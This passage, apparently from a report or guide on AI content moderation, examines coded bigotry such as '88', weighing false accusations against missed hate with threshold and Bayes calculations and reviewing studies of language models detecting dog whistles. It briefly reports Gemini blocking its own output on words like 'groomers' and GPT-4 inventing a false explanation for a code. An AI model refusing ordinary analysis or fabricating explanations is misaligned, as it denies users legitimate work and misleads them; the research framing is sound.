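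The photograph was very weak evidence. The "OK" sign acquired its racist meaning partly through a hoax on the message board 4chan, and some white supremacists then used it in earnest. But the ADL, as quoted in La Prensa San Diego's *SDG&E Employee Fired Over Alleged White Supremacist Hand Sign is a Latino* (2021), says that the "overwhelming usage" is still the traditional one, and that many people have faced false accusations over it since 2017. More than nine months after the photograph, Cafferty was still out of work, and prospective employers could find the picture with a quick search. Even if a platform quickly restores a deleted post, it can't undo what other people did while they believed the accusation.

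### Costs to everyone else

False positives also affect people nobody has accused. Someone who sees a neighbour punished for saying "inner city" may stop talking about urban poverty, and someone who sees a classmate punished for chanting "from the river to the sea" may stop talking about Gaza. A platform can easily overlook this harm because nobody can count the posts people decide not to write.

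The risk of removing legitimate speech is largest when a possible code is also the normal way to discuss something. *White by Another Name* reports four experiments with 4,307 participants on claims that American society is biased against Christians. White Christians thought that a politician who worried about anti-Christian bias would also be more willing to fight for white people. That is evidence of a racial signal. But Christians who complain of bias often have a real grievance about religion, and a platform that removed every such complaint would silence them.

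Finally, false accusations make true ones less believable. Hoffman, in *It's crying wolf all the way down*, discusses Scott Alexander's worry that people who call an ordinary politician "openly white supremacist" will have no words left for a candidate who really is one. In an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, which Hoffman also quotes, a woman in a restaurant points at another diner, shouts "Murderer!" and demands that the manager throw him out. She explains that the man was her husband's boss and worked her husband into an early grave. "Murderer" fits in a loose sense, but no manager would expel a customer over it.

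Hanson thinks the same goes for racism. In conversation, people can use a concept of racism that applies to nearly everyone a little, or one that depends on feelings nobody else can observe. But calling someone racist is also a demand that everyone else join in punishing them, and these concepts are too loose for that purpose. Hanson wants a narrower one, closer to what a court would use, especially in large and varied communities where the people doing the punishing aren't paying much attention. Social media platforms largely fit that description.

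Hoffman replies that the accusations were often more specific than their wording suggested. He followed Alexander's links to a dozen or so uses of phrases like "openly racist". About a third did look like crying wolf, but several cited something specific Trump had done, such as saying that an American-born judge could not hear his case fairly because the judge was "Mexican". Paul Ryan, then the leading Republican in Congress, had called that remark "the textbook definition of a racist comment". A loose word does less harm when the accuser also says exactly what happened, because readers can then judge the conduct themselves.

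Hanson's standard also works poorly for accusations about code, because codes are deniable and a rule that demands courtroom proof will rarely catch anyone who is careful. But a loose rule gives the bigot's defenders real injustices to cite. *The "Racist Card"*, a conference paper from August 2026, proposes that accusations of racism are losing their force because conservative leaders attack the accusers' motives. If so, every case like Cafferty's helps those leaders.

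Hanson describes a continuum of standards, strict for punishment and looser for talk, rather than asking for courtroom standards everywhere. An AI moderator can likewise require more certainty for some actions than for others, and it can work out how much each action needs.

### The threshold

Suppose the moderator assigns probability p to a post being coded bigotry. Let C_FP be the harm from a false positive and C_FN the harm from a false negative, and assume that correct decisions do no harm.

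1. If the moderator acts, it is wrong when the post is innocent. The expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
2. If it does nothing, it is wrong when the post is coded. The expected cost is p × C_FN.
3. Acting is better when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN.
4. Rearranged, the moderator should act when **p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**.

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If a platform decides that removing an innocent post is four times as bad as leaving a coded one up, the threshold for removal is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent. The platform might also consider adding a neutral note under the post that explains the innocent and neo-Nazi uses of 88. An unnecessary note is a small nuisance, so the platform might decide that failing to add a needed one is four times as bad. The threshold for a note is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent.

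A post that is 60 percent likely to be coded bigotry should therefore get the note and stay up. The same estimate can justify a note but not a removal, because wrongly removing a post does much more damage than wrongly adding a note.

The invented moderator from the first section can serve as a check. When 10 in 100 posts containing 88 were coded, 47 percent of the posts it flagged were coded. With no other information about a flagged post, the probability that it is coded is therefore 47 percent, which is high enough for a note but far too low for removal. When only 10 in 1,000 were coded, the probability was about 7 percent, and even a note would be a mistake.

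So far we have compared each action only with doing nothing. A platform that can choose between a note and removal has to measure all the harms on the same scale. In the table below, a coded post does 8 units of harm if the moderator leaves it alone. A note prevents half of that harm, and removal prevents all of it. Removing an innocent post does 32 units of harm, and putting a note on one does 1. The ratio of the harm done by acting on an innocent post to the harm prevented by acting on a coded one is therefore still 4 to 1 for removal and 1 to 4 for a note.

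| Probability that the post is coded | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of a note | Expected cost of removal | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 28.8 | Nothing |
| 60% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.8 | Note |
| 85% | 6.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | Note |
| 95% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 1.6 | Removal |

At 85 percent confidence, removal is better than doing nothing, as the formula predicts, but the note is better than either. When a note is available, removal is worthwhile only above about 89 percent, because the note would already prevent part of the harm. A platform with mild options should therefore remove less than one that can only delete or ignore.

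The numbers are made up, and real harms are much harder to estimate, so the formula can make guesswork look precise. But a platform that refuses to estimate the harms still chooses a ratio when it sets a threshold. Removing everything above 50 percent treats a wrongful removal as exactly as bad as a missed dog whistle, which few people would defend if asked. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. Taken literally, that ratio sets the threshold at 91 percent.

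A more serious problem is that readers who see a paragraph about neo-Nazis under Karl's holiday photographs may decide that the platform is accusing him. If they do, a mistaken note does much more harm, and 20 percent is too low a threshold. The formula also needs accurate probabilities. A model that is right only 60 percent of the time when it assigns a probability of 80 percent will remove many posts that it should have left up.

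### Who should set the costs

The San Diego company had to decide whether to fire Cafferty about two weeks after George Floyd's murder, with angry strangers watching. Cafferty's lawyer says it sacrificed him so that the online mob would move on. Whether or not that is true, the company had an incentive to fire him, because keeping him would have brought it bad publicity, while wrongly firing him mostly hurt Cafferty. A platform has a similar incentive. Left to itself, it may count the complaints of advertisers and politicians and overlook the user with 200 followers.

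The platform still has to choose the numbers, since it writes the rules and is responsible for them. But it should publish them, and consult both the groups that coded hostility targets and the people it is likely to flag by mistake. Some people belong to both, because moderation models tend to over-flag certain minorities' speech. The test results that the Oversight Board wants Meta to publish would be more useful if readers also knew how Meta weighs missed hostility against mistaken flags.

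The model should not decide afresh for each post how bad a wrongful penalty is compared with missed bigotry. If it could, it might require 90 percent certainty before acting against a speaker it found sympathetic and 50 percent for one it didn't, while its probabilities still looked fair. The platform can adjust the comparison for the size of the audience or the severity of the penalty, as long as it fixes those adjustments in advance, but not for the speaker's politics. A "globalist" post from the right and a "Zionist" post from the left should get the same treatment if they have the same reach and the same probability of being coded hostility towards Jews.

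In a private chat, by contrast, the assistant doesn't have to reach a verdict. It can tell the user that a remark is probably innocent, with perhaps a one in five chance of being coded bigotry, and explain what would change that estimate. The user then decides how to respond, and has the best idea of how much harm a mistake would do. Someone deciding whether to mute an acquaintance can reasonably act on a one in five chance, since muting an innocent person does little harm.

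However, the assistant should notice when the stakes rise. Suppose Cafferty's accuser had shown it the photograph and said he was about to send it to Cafferty's employer. The assistant could still have explained both meanings of the "OK" sign, but it should also have told him that the photograph was far too weak as evidence to justify a complaint that could get someone fired.

When Grok answers under a post on X, strangers may act on the reply, for example by writing to the poster's employer. Publicly saying that a named person is using neo-Nazi code can do more damage than deleting the post, so a bot should be at least as sure before saying it as before removing a post. If it is less sure, it can explain what the expression means and say that it doesn't know whether this speaker meant it that way.

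## Checking whether the expression has a coded meaning

Before a bot like Grok can explain an expression's coded meaning, it has to establish that some in-group uses the expression that way. This is easy for 88, which the ADL has catalogued, but many accusations concern phrases that are much less well documented. For those, a model can rely on what it learned in training, look the phrase up in a glossary of dog whistles, or read what members of the supposed in-group have written.

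### What GPT-3 knew

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of whether a language model can identify what dog whistles mean in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*. They began by compiling a glossary of 340 English expressions, mostly American, from academic papers, news stories, blogs and community-edited wikis. Each entry gives the coded meaning, the kind of person who uses it, an explanation with its source, and at least one real example.

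Of the glossary's 340 entries, 87 only signal who the speaker is, as an emoji in a screen name can. Another 135 refer to a group of people, such as "cosmopolitan" for Jews, and the other 118 name a policy, a value or another idea, such as "law and order". The glossary labels 193 entries as formal, meaning a politician might say them in a speech, and 147 as informal, most of them from the internet.

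The researchers then asked GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, what each expression meant. Some prompts began with a definition of a dog whistle, and some included the word "secretly", as in "'cosmopolitan' secretly means". The lead author read all 5,760 answers and marked the ones that contained the coded meaning.

| Share of answers with the coded meaning | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
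|---|---|---|
| No definition in the prompt | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| Definition in the prompt | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 could evidently identify far more coded meanings than it gave unprompted. At least one version of the prompt produced the coded meaning for 80 percent of the expressions. Across all the prompts, GPT-3 gave the coded meaning in 56.0 percent of answers about formal expressions but only 29.4 percent of answers about online ones. It did worst on transphobic expressions, at 23 percent, perhaps because many of them are recent or consist of emojis.

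The test has a serious gap, though, because it included only expressions that the glossary lists as dog whistles. The 54.3 percent is therefore a kind of recall, and the test doesn't show how often the same prompt would produce a sinister meaning for an innocent word. A second experiment, which asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles itself, comes closer to measuring this. GPT-3 came up with 153 of the 340. When the researchers checked the terms it offered most often, about two thirds were real dog whistles on average, but only half were when the prompt asked for transphobic ones.

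Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer. They took 237 hateful sentences with a gap for a group's name and filled the gap with an ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective rated the sentences as less toxic when they contained a dog whistle, whether the target was Black, Jewish or transgender people. A writer could therefore lower the toxicity score of an openly hateful sentence by changing one noun. Slurs also scored lower on average than ordinary group names, possibly because Perspective did not recognise some of them as words for people.

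### Newer models

These results are out of date, since GPT-3 is several generations old and Perspective is about to close. There seems to be no published test of whether the leading models of late 2026 know what dog whistles mean. They would almost certainly beat GPT-3, but that may be partly because they have memorised the glossary, which has been online since 2023.

The closest recent evidence comes from restaurant reviews. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) studied how Chinese-speaking customers use coded language on Google Maps to hide complaints from business owners and translation software. "Newspaper eat" is an English rendering of two Chinese syllables that sound like "not tasty" when spoken quickly. The researchers labelled 7,744 reviews and tested whether several models could identify the 900 that contained such codes.

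DeepSeek-V3.2 did best overall, with a precision of 77 percent and a recall of 79 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 92 percent of the coded reviews, but a third of its flags were wrong. GPT-5-mini had a precision of 69 percent and a recall of 80 percent. These scores are respectable, but codes are unusually common in the dataset. When the researchers read 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews, they found codes in only 19, or 0.35 percent. If DeepSeek made errors at the same rates on those reviews, only about one in twelve of its flags would be right. The true figure might be better, since some of the uncoded reviews in the dataset were included because they looked coded.

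The reviews are also an imperfect substitute for dog whistles. Most of their codes are puns, which a model can solve by sounding them out, but sounding out "cosmopolitan" doesn't reveal that it can mean Jewish. In both cases, though, codes can be hard to tell from dialect. The two people who labelled the reviews disagreed mainly about whether an odd spelling was a code or dialect, and one suspected code turned out to be a Beijing expression. An AI moderator could similarly mistake an ordinary use of "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jew that antisemites have taken up, or "baby mama", which comes from African American English, for a code.

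### Where a model's knowledge comes from

Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 could have learned coded meanings either from extremists' own use of the codes or by memorising articles that call certain phrases dog whistles. The difference matters for an accused speaker because extremists' posts are direct evidence that a code exists, while an article may be only an earlier accusation.

Training data probably contains both extremist writing and news stories about extremists. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of text used to train the OLMo language models. Language models flagged possible extremist texts, and Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of them closely. Ten contained extremist narratives, six more were hate speech, and four were only news stories about extremists.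 The researchers conclude that Dolma probably contains hundreds of thousands of extremist or hateful documents. Most of Dolma comes from collections that other developers also use, so other models have probably been trained on much of the same material.

When a model identifies "globalist" as code for Jews, it usually can't show whether it learned this from antisemites or from their critics. If newspapers accuse enough politicians of using a phrase as code, a model trained on those newspapers will treat the phrase as code, whether or not the accusations were true. So when the stakes are high, the model's memory should be treated as a reason to look for evidence rather than as evidence.

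### Reading the in-group's own posts

The best evidence is a record of how the in-group talks. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums, Incels (for men who blame women for their lack of sex) and Stormfront (for white supremacists). They used a statistical method to pick out 3,050 words on each forum that seemed distinctive. Doctoral researchers who study these groups then looked at ten uses of each word and judged whether seeing it in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the group. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront. The test used the rejected words as innocent examples, which the GPT-3 experiment lacked.

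Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, then wrote definitions for 300 in-group terms from each forum. Experts judged 44.7 percent of its Incels definitions correct when it received only the term and a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3 percent correct when it received fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term. With ten posts, they judged 73.5 percent of its Stormfront definitions correct. The white supremacists on Stormfront rely more on acronyms and symbols, which a reader can't work out from context. For example, Llama expanded KLASP, a Ku Klux Klan sign-off that stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount".

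This result is strong and easy to apply. A platform that wants its moderator to understand a suspicious word should supply examples of the word in use. But when models had to decide whether a word was in-group language at all, adding posts raised recall and lowered precision. de Kock and colleagues think this may be because the prompt included the name of the forum, which linked the word to the group. Extremists also use words in their ordinary senses. For example, "Apache" can refer to a transphobic joke about identifying as an attack helicopter, but all ten example posts that Llama received for the word were about real helicopters.

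Much of this vocabulary isn't dog-whistling. "Looksmaxx", for example, is a word Incels use for improving one's appearance, and it has no ordinary meaning that could conceal a coded one. A model that can define it may still struggle with a phrase like "dual citizens", which antisemites use to question the loyalty of Jews and other people use for anyone with two passports.

### Finding codes that nobody has listed

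In-groups also change their codes once moderators recognize them. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan started "Operation Google", which replaced slurs with familiar product names, such as "Google" for Black people and "Skittle" for Muslims. A filter that checks only for known codes will miss new ones. Wu, Kikkisetti and colleagues therefore propose a tool that finds new terms and leaves people to judge them (Digital Hate Review, September 2026).

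Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, turned this search into a test. A program receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles in it, and has to find the rest. There are three collections:

- 16,000 Reddit posts, each of which contains a dog whistle according to GPT-4
- about 300,000 posts from Gab, a network popular with the far right
- 7 million tweets, a million of which contain a term from the 2023 glossary

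The researchers' own program, EarShot, works in three steps.

1. It converts every post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. For each post that contains a known dog whistle, it finds the most similar other post.
3. It either asks a language model to list the dog whistles in those similar posts, or discards the posts that don't look hateful or coded and extracts keywords from the rest.

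The table shows the best results. The F-score combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. This version gives more weight to precision, to reduce the work for people who check the output.

| Collection | Best earlier method, F-score | EarShot, F-score | EarShot, precision | EarShot, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9 | 23.3 | 20.3% | 56.3% |
| Gab | 1.9 | 5.7 | 14.8% | 1.7% |
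| Twitter | 2.5 | 4.6 | 10.0% | 1.5% |

Sasse and colleagues say the earlier methods scored below 5 percent, which is true of all but one result. EarShot is clearly better, but it finds almost nothing outside the artificial Reddit collection. Another version found 60 percent of the codes on Twitter, but under 1 percent of the terms it proposed were on the list. EarShot never found a coded emoji, and it missed recent codes such as "jogger". It used small language models, with at most 13 billion parameters, so a current model would probably do better.

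The scoring is also questionable. A term counts as correct only if it matches the reference list, so a real code that nobody had recorded would count as a mistake. "Middle class" counted as correct because it was on the list, and Sasse and colleagues cite it as an example of the more complex phrases that EarShot can capture.

### How far to trust a glossary

The list for Gab and Twitter was the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues, and the Reddit list overlaps heavily with it. Together they include "public school", "single parent", "working class" and "cut taxes". Some people have no doubt used each of these terms with a racial meaning, but most people who say "public school" mean it literally. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that the innocent meaning may be more common for most entries.

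Some of the glossary's entries rest on academic research, while others draw on RationalWiki, a community-edited site, including its "Alt-right glossary" and its "TERF glossary". (TERF is a mostly hostile name for feminists who don't accept trans women as women.) The entry for "sex-based rights" cites a Medium post by David Allsopp, who calls the phrase a slippery code word for bigotry. According to the entry, its coded meaning is that trans people threaten the rights of other women. Allsopp may be right that this position is bigoted, but many people who use the phrase say openly that the two groups' rights conflict. The entry's own example is a tweet in which J.K. Rowling complains about leftists who want women to give up their rights.

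Essays by a movement's opponents are useful leads, especially when they quote its members talking to each other. In-groups seldom explain their codes to researchers, since a code is less useful once outsiders know it, and opponents who read the movement's posts every day may understand its habits better than any academic. But an essay that only asserts the hidden meaning is another accusation and doesn't show that the expression is coded.

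The glossary is also lopsided. Only three of its 340 entries mark the speaker as liberal, compared with 73 antisemitic, 73 transphobic and 76 racist ones. The right may use more coded bigotry, or people may have looked harder for it there. A conservative could use the same method to compile a rival glossary, listing "equity" as code for discrimination against white people and citing a columnist who hates the word. A moderator should treat entries from both glossaries the same way.

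Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026) go further in *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, listing "secure the border" and "cartel" as dog whistles about Hispanic people, and "high iq" and "foreigner" as dog whistles about Asians. They credit the 2023 glossary, but it had only six anti-Latino and three anti-Asian entries when it came out, so it isn't clear where all of these terms come from.

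There is a good case for including phrases such as "secure the border" in the study's list. The list, which also contains slurs and ordinary words such as "Asian", is used only to find Reddit posts that might contain racial stereotypes. A language model then reads each remaining post in full and judges whether it contains one. It found a stereotype in 3,600 of 25,549 posts, or 14 percent. Leaving out "secure the border" would have excluded any post that used the phrase to attack Latinos. Including it did little harm, because the model could reject posts without stereotypes afterwards.

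A list of terms for finding possible dog whistles can cause errors when people use it to decide which posts contain them. Sasse and colleagues counted a million tweets as containing dog whistles because they contained listed words, although they acknowledge that this could produce false positives. A test built that way would mark a model wrong for reading "secure the border" as a demand for border security. Developers who train models to score well on it will teach them to classify a policy as racist even though many voters of all races support it. A broad list is fine for deciding which posts to look at, but a list used to grade models or penalise users should include only codes with evidence from the in-group or from experiments, and the labels should apply to individual posts rather than words.

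### Meanings that change

A glossary entry can also be out of date. Mendelsohn and colleagues tracked the politics of members of Congress who used certain phrases. In 1988, the year of the Bush campaign's ad, those who mentioned Willie Horton were extremely conservative on average. Soon afterwards, the members mentioning him were much more liberal, presumably because many were using his name referentially, to criticise the ad. The researchers conclude that the name no longer worked as a dog whistle. But it is still in the glossary, so a model that matched words against entries would flag the ad's critics.

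They found the opposite trend for "property rights", which has become increasingly associated with conservatives since the 1960s, and for "welfare reform", which moved right in the 1990s. Such a shift is weaker evidence of a coded meaning than it looks, because a party may use a phrase more often simply because it adopted the policy.

The date of a post can also show that its author wasn't using a code. "Jogger" became a code for Black people in 2020, after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running, so nobody who complained about joggers in 2018 was using it that way. A model's training doesn't cover codes that appeared after it ended, so the model has to search for them.

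### Invented meanings

In a small trial, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify the dog whistle in the message "Did you see Kyle? He's about this tall". "See Kyle" sounds like "Sieg Heil", and showing someone's height gives the speaker an excuse to extend an arm. GPT-4 correctly labeled the message white supremacist but gave a false explanation. It suggested that the message might refer to a "K" hand sign in which the fingers form the letters W and P, and that white supremacists are sometimes associated with the name Kyle. This might have led a user who believed it to suspect people named Kyle, while a user who saw only the label would have thought that the model had recognized the code.

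People also read coded meanings into ordinary words because of the words around them. Sasse and colleagues present "oligarchy" as a new antisemitic dog whistle that EarShot discovered, based on a Gab post attacking a "DeepState-Oligarchy". They reason that "deep state" often implies a Jewish conspiracy and that "oligarchy" appeared beside it. But left-wing politicians often denounce oligarchy, and a word doesn't become coded by appearing next to one that is. They also list "brainwashing". In one of their examples, the poster uses a slur for Jews and insists that truth isn't brainwashing but the antidote to Jewish "lies". The post is antisemitic because of the slur, and it uses "brainwashing" in its ordinary sense.

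An invented meaning is hard to refute, because a secret code is supposed to leave few traces. Leading questions make invention more likely. Asking "What does this secretly mean?" presupposes a secret meaning, as did the instruction to GPT-4 to identify "the dogwhistle". But the GPT-3 results show that a neutral question can miss real codes. A moderator can therefore use the leading question to collect candidate meanings, then discard any for which it can't find a source independent of the accusation. It can also ask the same question about a few random words, such as "tablespoon". If the answers give those words coded meanings too, the answer about the original expression isn't evidence that it has one.

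### A checklist

An AI moderator that has found a possible coded meaning should be able to answer four questions about it.

1. Who documented the meaning? Posts by the in-group are best, followed by experts who quote such posts. For phrases that may work by association, such as "inner city", the evidence should come from experiments. Ten articles that all cite the same wiki count as one source.
2. In which community? A code on Stormfront may be unknown on a gardening forum, and a word that looks coded may be another community's dialect.
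3. When? The source should show that the code was in use when the speaker made the remark.
4. How common is innocent use? If nearly everyone uses the expression innocently, the existence of a code barely raises the probability that this speaker meant it.

*ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxic comments in French, includes the remark that something is "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes". In some French online subcultures, "Suédois" ("Swede") is a sarcastic word for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent, and it gets past automated filters. GPT-4o-mini took the remark to be about actual Swedes, and *ToxiFrench* notes that a human who didn't know the code would probably have done the same.

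Researchers documented the coded meaning in particular French subcultures in 2025, but almost everyone else who writes "Suédois" means people from Sweden. A moderator on a forum where the code is current should therefore take the coded reading seriously, and one on a travel site should ignore it unless something else in the post suggests it. If the moderator finds no source, it should tell the user that it found no evidence of a coded meaning. That wording leaves open the possibility that a very new or very small in-group has one.

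## Judging whether this speaker used the coded meaning

A moderator that knows what "Suédois" can mean on a French forum still has to work out whether a particular commenter was talking about Swedes. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mixtral and an early Gemini could make this kind of judgment. Those models are now several generations old, so current ones would probably do better.

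The first test had 100 sentences. Half contained a dog whistle from the 2023 glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues, a quarter used a glossary word without its coded meaning, and the rest contained no glossary word. The models had to decide whether each sentence contained a dog whistle and, if it did, identify and define it. For comparison, 62 crowdworkers answered the same questions, choosing the words and definitions from lists.

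| Share of correct answers | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | GPT-4, shown examples first | Gemini, shown examples first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog whistle? | 66.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Which expression is it? | 49.0% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| What does it mean? | 47.3% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 73.5% |

GPT-4 got 85 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, but some of those answers were right for the wrong reason. The models often mistook another provocative word for the dog whistle, or found the right word but couldn't explain it. An AI moderator should therefore have to name the expression and its coded meaning before it penalises anyone, so that a reviewer can check the reason as well as the verdict. The test also provides little evidence about people like Karl with his 88, because only 25 of its sentences used a suspicious word innocently.

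### Sorting ten uses of one word

Kruk and colleagues got better results by asking a narrower question:

1. They told the model what a dog whistle is, named one expression and gave its coded meaning.
2. They showed the model about ten sentences containing that expression, some coded and some innocent.
3. The model labelled each sentence and explained why.
4. They repeated the request in separate conversations, up to five times, and kept only the labels that never changed.

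The model can compare the sentences with one another, and the repetition removes answers that it reached more or less by chance. GPT-4's precision reached about 96 percent on 124 sentences covering 13 expressions, but discarding the unstable answers also lowered recall. Newer models show the same trade-off. In Wan and colleagues' study of coded restaurant reviews, no model had both the best precision and the best recall.

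The method didn't suit Gemini, whose answers changed so much between runs that its scores fell sharply with repetition. Gemini also sometimes blocked its own output when a sentence contained a word such as "groomers". A moderator built on such a model could fail on the posts it was meant to judge.

Kruk and colleagues then applied the method to real text from 45 Reddit forums and more than a century of speeches in Congress. They found about 7 million matches for expressions from the glossary. GPT-4 classified 100,000 of these matches three times each and consistently labelled 16,550 as coded. The researchers checked 400 of those by hand and agreed with 85.3 percent of the labels.

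The drop from 96 percent isn't surprising. Every group of sentences in the test included some coded uses. Ten random sentences containing "single" may include none, but the question in the prompt is still which ones are dog whistles. The test also excluded the few sentences whose labels the researchers disagreed about.

In some of the errors, the term had a coded meaning, but not the one in the glossary. The glossary lists "terrorist" as code for the idea that Muslims in general are a threat, but one Reddit commenter used it for the liberals who had supposedly made a Ninja Turtle gay. Counting such cases as correct raises precision to 89.4 percent. Most of the remaining errors were referential uses, or uses by people who didn't mean to discriminate.

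Kruk and colleagues compare two members of Congress who used the word "terrorist". In 2001 Cynthia McKinney told the House that Muslims were worried the United States would "turn its terrorist campaign into a war against Islam". The researchers count this as referential because she was drawing attention to hostility towards Muslims. In 2003 Robert Byrd warned the Senate of "terrorists lying in wait for the chance to cripple our economy", which the researchers count as an intentional dog whistle.

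The label on Byrd's sentence is doubtful, because the sentence doesn't mention Muslims and Byrd was a leading opponent of the invasion of Iraq. Plenty of people in 2003 feared terrorists without thinking that Muslims in general were dangerous. If the researchers judged many of the 400 examples this way, the true precision is lower than 85.3 percent.

### How often these words are coded

In the dataset, the rough base rate of coded uses is about 14 percent. GPT-4 labelled 16,550 of 100,000 matches as coded, and about 85.3 percent of those labels were right, which leaves roughly 14,100 coded uses.

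The true share in this material could be higher, because GPT-4 missed some coded uses and the repeated runs discarded others. But there are stronger reasons to expect a lower figure elsewhere. The researchers chose the Reddit forums for being controversial, including the racist forum Coontown and several forums for incels. They also excluded or reduced a few words that are nearly always innocent, for example by dropping "federal reserve" from the Congressional data and sampling "based" and "single" less often on Reddit. And 14 percent is an average over about 300 expressions, so we can infer little from it about any one of them.

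Ordinary social media contains much less hate. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used human labels for 240,000 tweets chosen at random from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful, ranging from 0.2 percent in Kenya to 1.7 percent in India. The tweets didn't have to contain a suspicious word, so these aren't base rates for dog whistles. But they suggest that a moderator shouldn't apply the 14 percent figure to a platform where most posts are everyday conversation.

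The same study shows that testing detectors only on convenient examples can overstate how well they work. The study's measure was average precision, which averages a detector's precision over stricter and looser settings. Perspective API and a range of other detectors scored 87.2 percent on sentences written to test them, but 9.4 percent on the random tweets. The scores fell partly because hatred is rare in random tweets, but also because the detectors confused it with ordinary rudeness, which is far more common.

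### From a verdict to a probability

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the quality of the judge. Suppose an AI moderator has a sensitivity of 85 percent, meaning that it flags 85 percent of coded uses (sensitivity is another name for recall). Its specificity is also 85 percent, so it correctly passes 85 percent of innocent uses and flags the other 15 percent. If b is the base rate, then:

**P(coded, given a flag) = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))**

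If 15 percent of uses are coded, this probability is (0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85), or 50 percent. If 1 percent are coded, it is (0.85 × 0.01) / (0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.99), or about 5 percent. Given the harms assumed earlier for a post about 88, a 50 percent probability would justify adding an explanatory note but not removing the post, and a 5 percent probability would justify neither.

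The rule is easier to use with odds. Odds of 15 to 85 mean 15 coded uses for every 85 innocent ones. This moderator is 85/15, or about 5.7, times as likely to flag a coded use as an innocent one, so a flag multiplies the odds by about 5.7. Odds of 15 to 85 become 1 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become about 5.7 to 99.

The moderator should weigh any other clue the same way, by asking how many times more likely it would be to appear if the speaker meant the code than if they didn't. A clue that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged, however sinister it looks. Nobody has measured these ratios for most clues, so the moderator has to estimate them, but even a rough estimate requires it to consider the innocent explanation.

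### Evidence about the speaker

The sentence itself is often enough to show whether the speaker used the coded meaning. In a recipe that calls for soy sauce, "soy" refers to soybeans, whereas "soy face" is an insult to a man's masculinity. Quotation marks and phrases such as "he said" often indicate that the speaker is talking about the term or quoting someone else, and detectors handle these cases badly. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, detectors wrongly ranked one tweet among the most hateful when its writer was asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". But a harmless subject doesn't always rule out the coded meaning. De Kock and colleagues point out that extremists also use their own vocabulary to signal membership when they discuss harmless things.

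The messages before a remark can change whether people judge it abusive. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) compared the labels people gave tweets with and without the preceding messages. People called 18 percent of the tweets abusive when they saw them alone, and 10 percent when they also saw the earlier messages. The labels made with context rest on more evidence, though some of the changed labels may be wrong. An assistant that receives only a screenshot of one remark should expect it to look worse than it would in the thread.

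Background information from outside the conversation can mislead. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short explanation of each tweet and gave it to a separate hate speech classifier. The best version improved the overall score from 0.72 to 0.75 out of 1. But among roughly 4,300 test tweets, it flagged 187 harmless ones that the classifier had previously passed and missed 158 hateful ones that it had caught.

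What a word means to extremists isn't evidence that a particular speaker is one of them. One of the harmless tweets said "this is what becoming a groyper does to your life". Groypers are followers of the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, and the writer was warning people not to become one. The added explanation linked groypers to hateful ideologies, and the classifier then flagged the warning.

The audience matters because a coded message works only if some readers understand it. But if the moderator has already used the forum to set the base rate, it has accounted for the audience and shouldn't raise the odds again for the same reason.

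A speaker's history is most useful when it covers the same expression or the same group. If Karl has for years posted photographs of his 1988 birth certificate or his favourite racing car, numbered 88, his use of 88 is probably innocent. A history of mocking Jews would make the coded meaning more likely. Rude posts about football referees would be irrelevant. Older posts are better evidence than ones written after the accusation, when Karl knows people are looking.

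Unusual wording is a clue if a plainer alternative was available. The Homeland Security press release gave "88" as a count in a document that mostly used percentages, which is why journalists noticed it. But the alternative has to mean the same thing. A critic who says a politician could have avoided "inner city" should be able to suggest another phrase for the poor neighbourhoods near the centre of a large city, and explain why the politician would naturally have chosen it.

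Finally, someone can ask the speaker what they meant. A bare denial or an angry reply is weak evidence, since bigots and innocent people both respond in these ways. An explanation is stronger evidence if it is specific and someone can check it against things that happened before the accusation. For example, "88 is my birth year" is a good explanation only if the speaker was born in 1988.

### Counting one clue several times

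Multiplying the odds for each clue works only if the clues are independent. Suppose Karl uses the name karl88 on a forum, in his email address and in an online game. Someone who picks a username because of his birth year will usually reuse it, so the second and third 88s add almost nothing to the first, even if an accuser lists all three as separate evidence. A 14 next to the 88 would be new evidence, because his birth year doesn't explain it.

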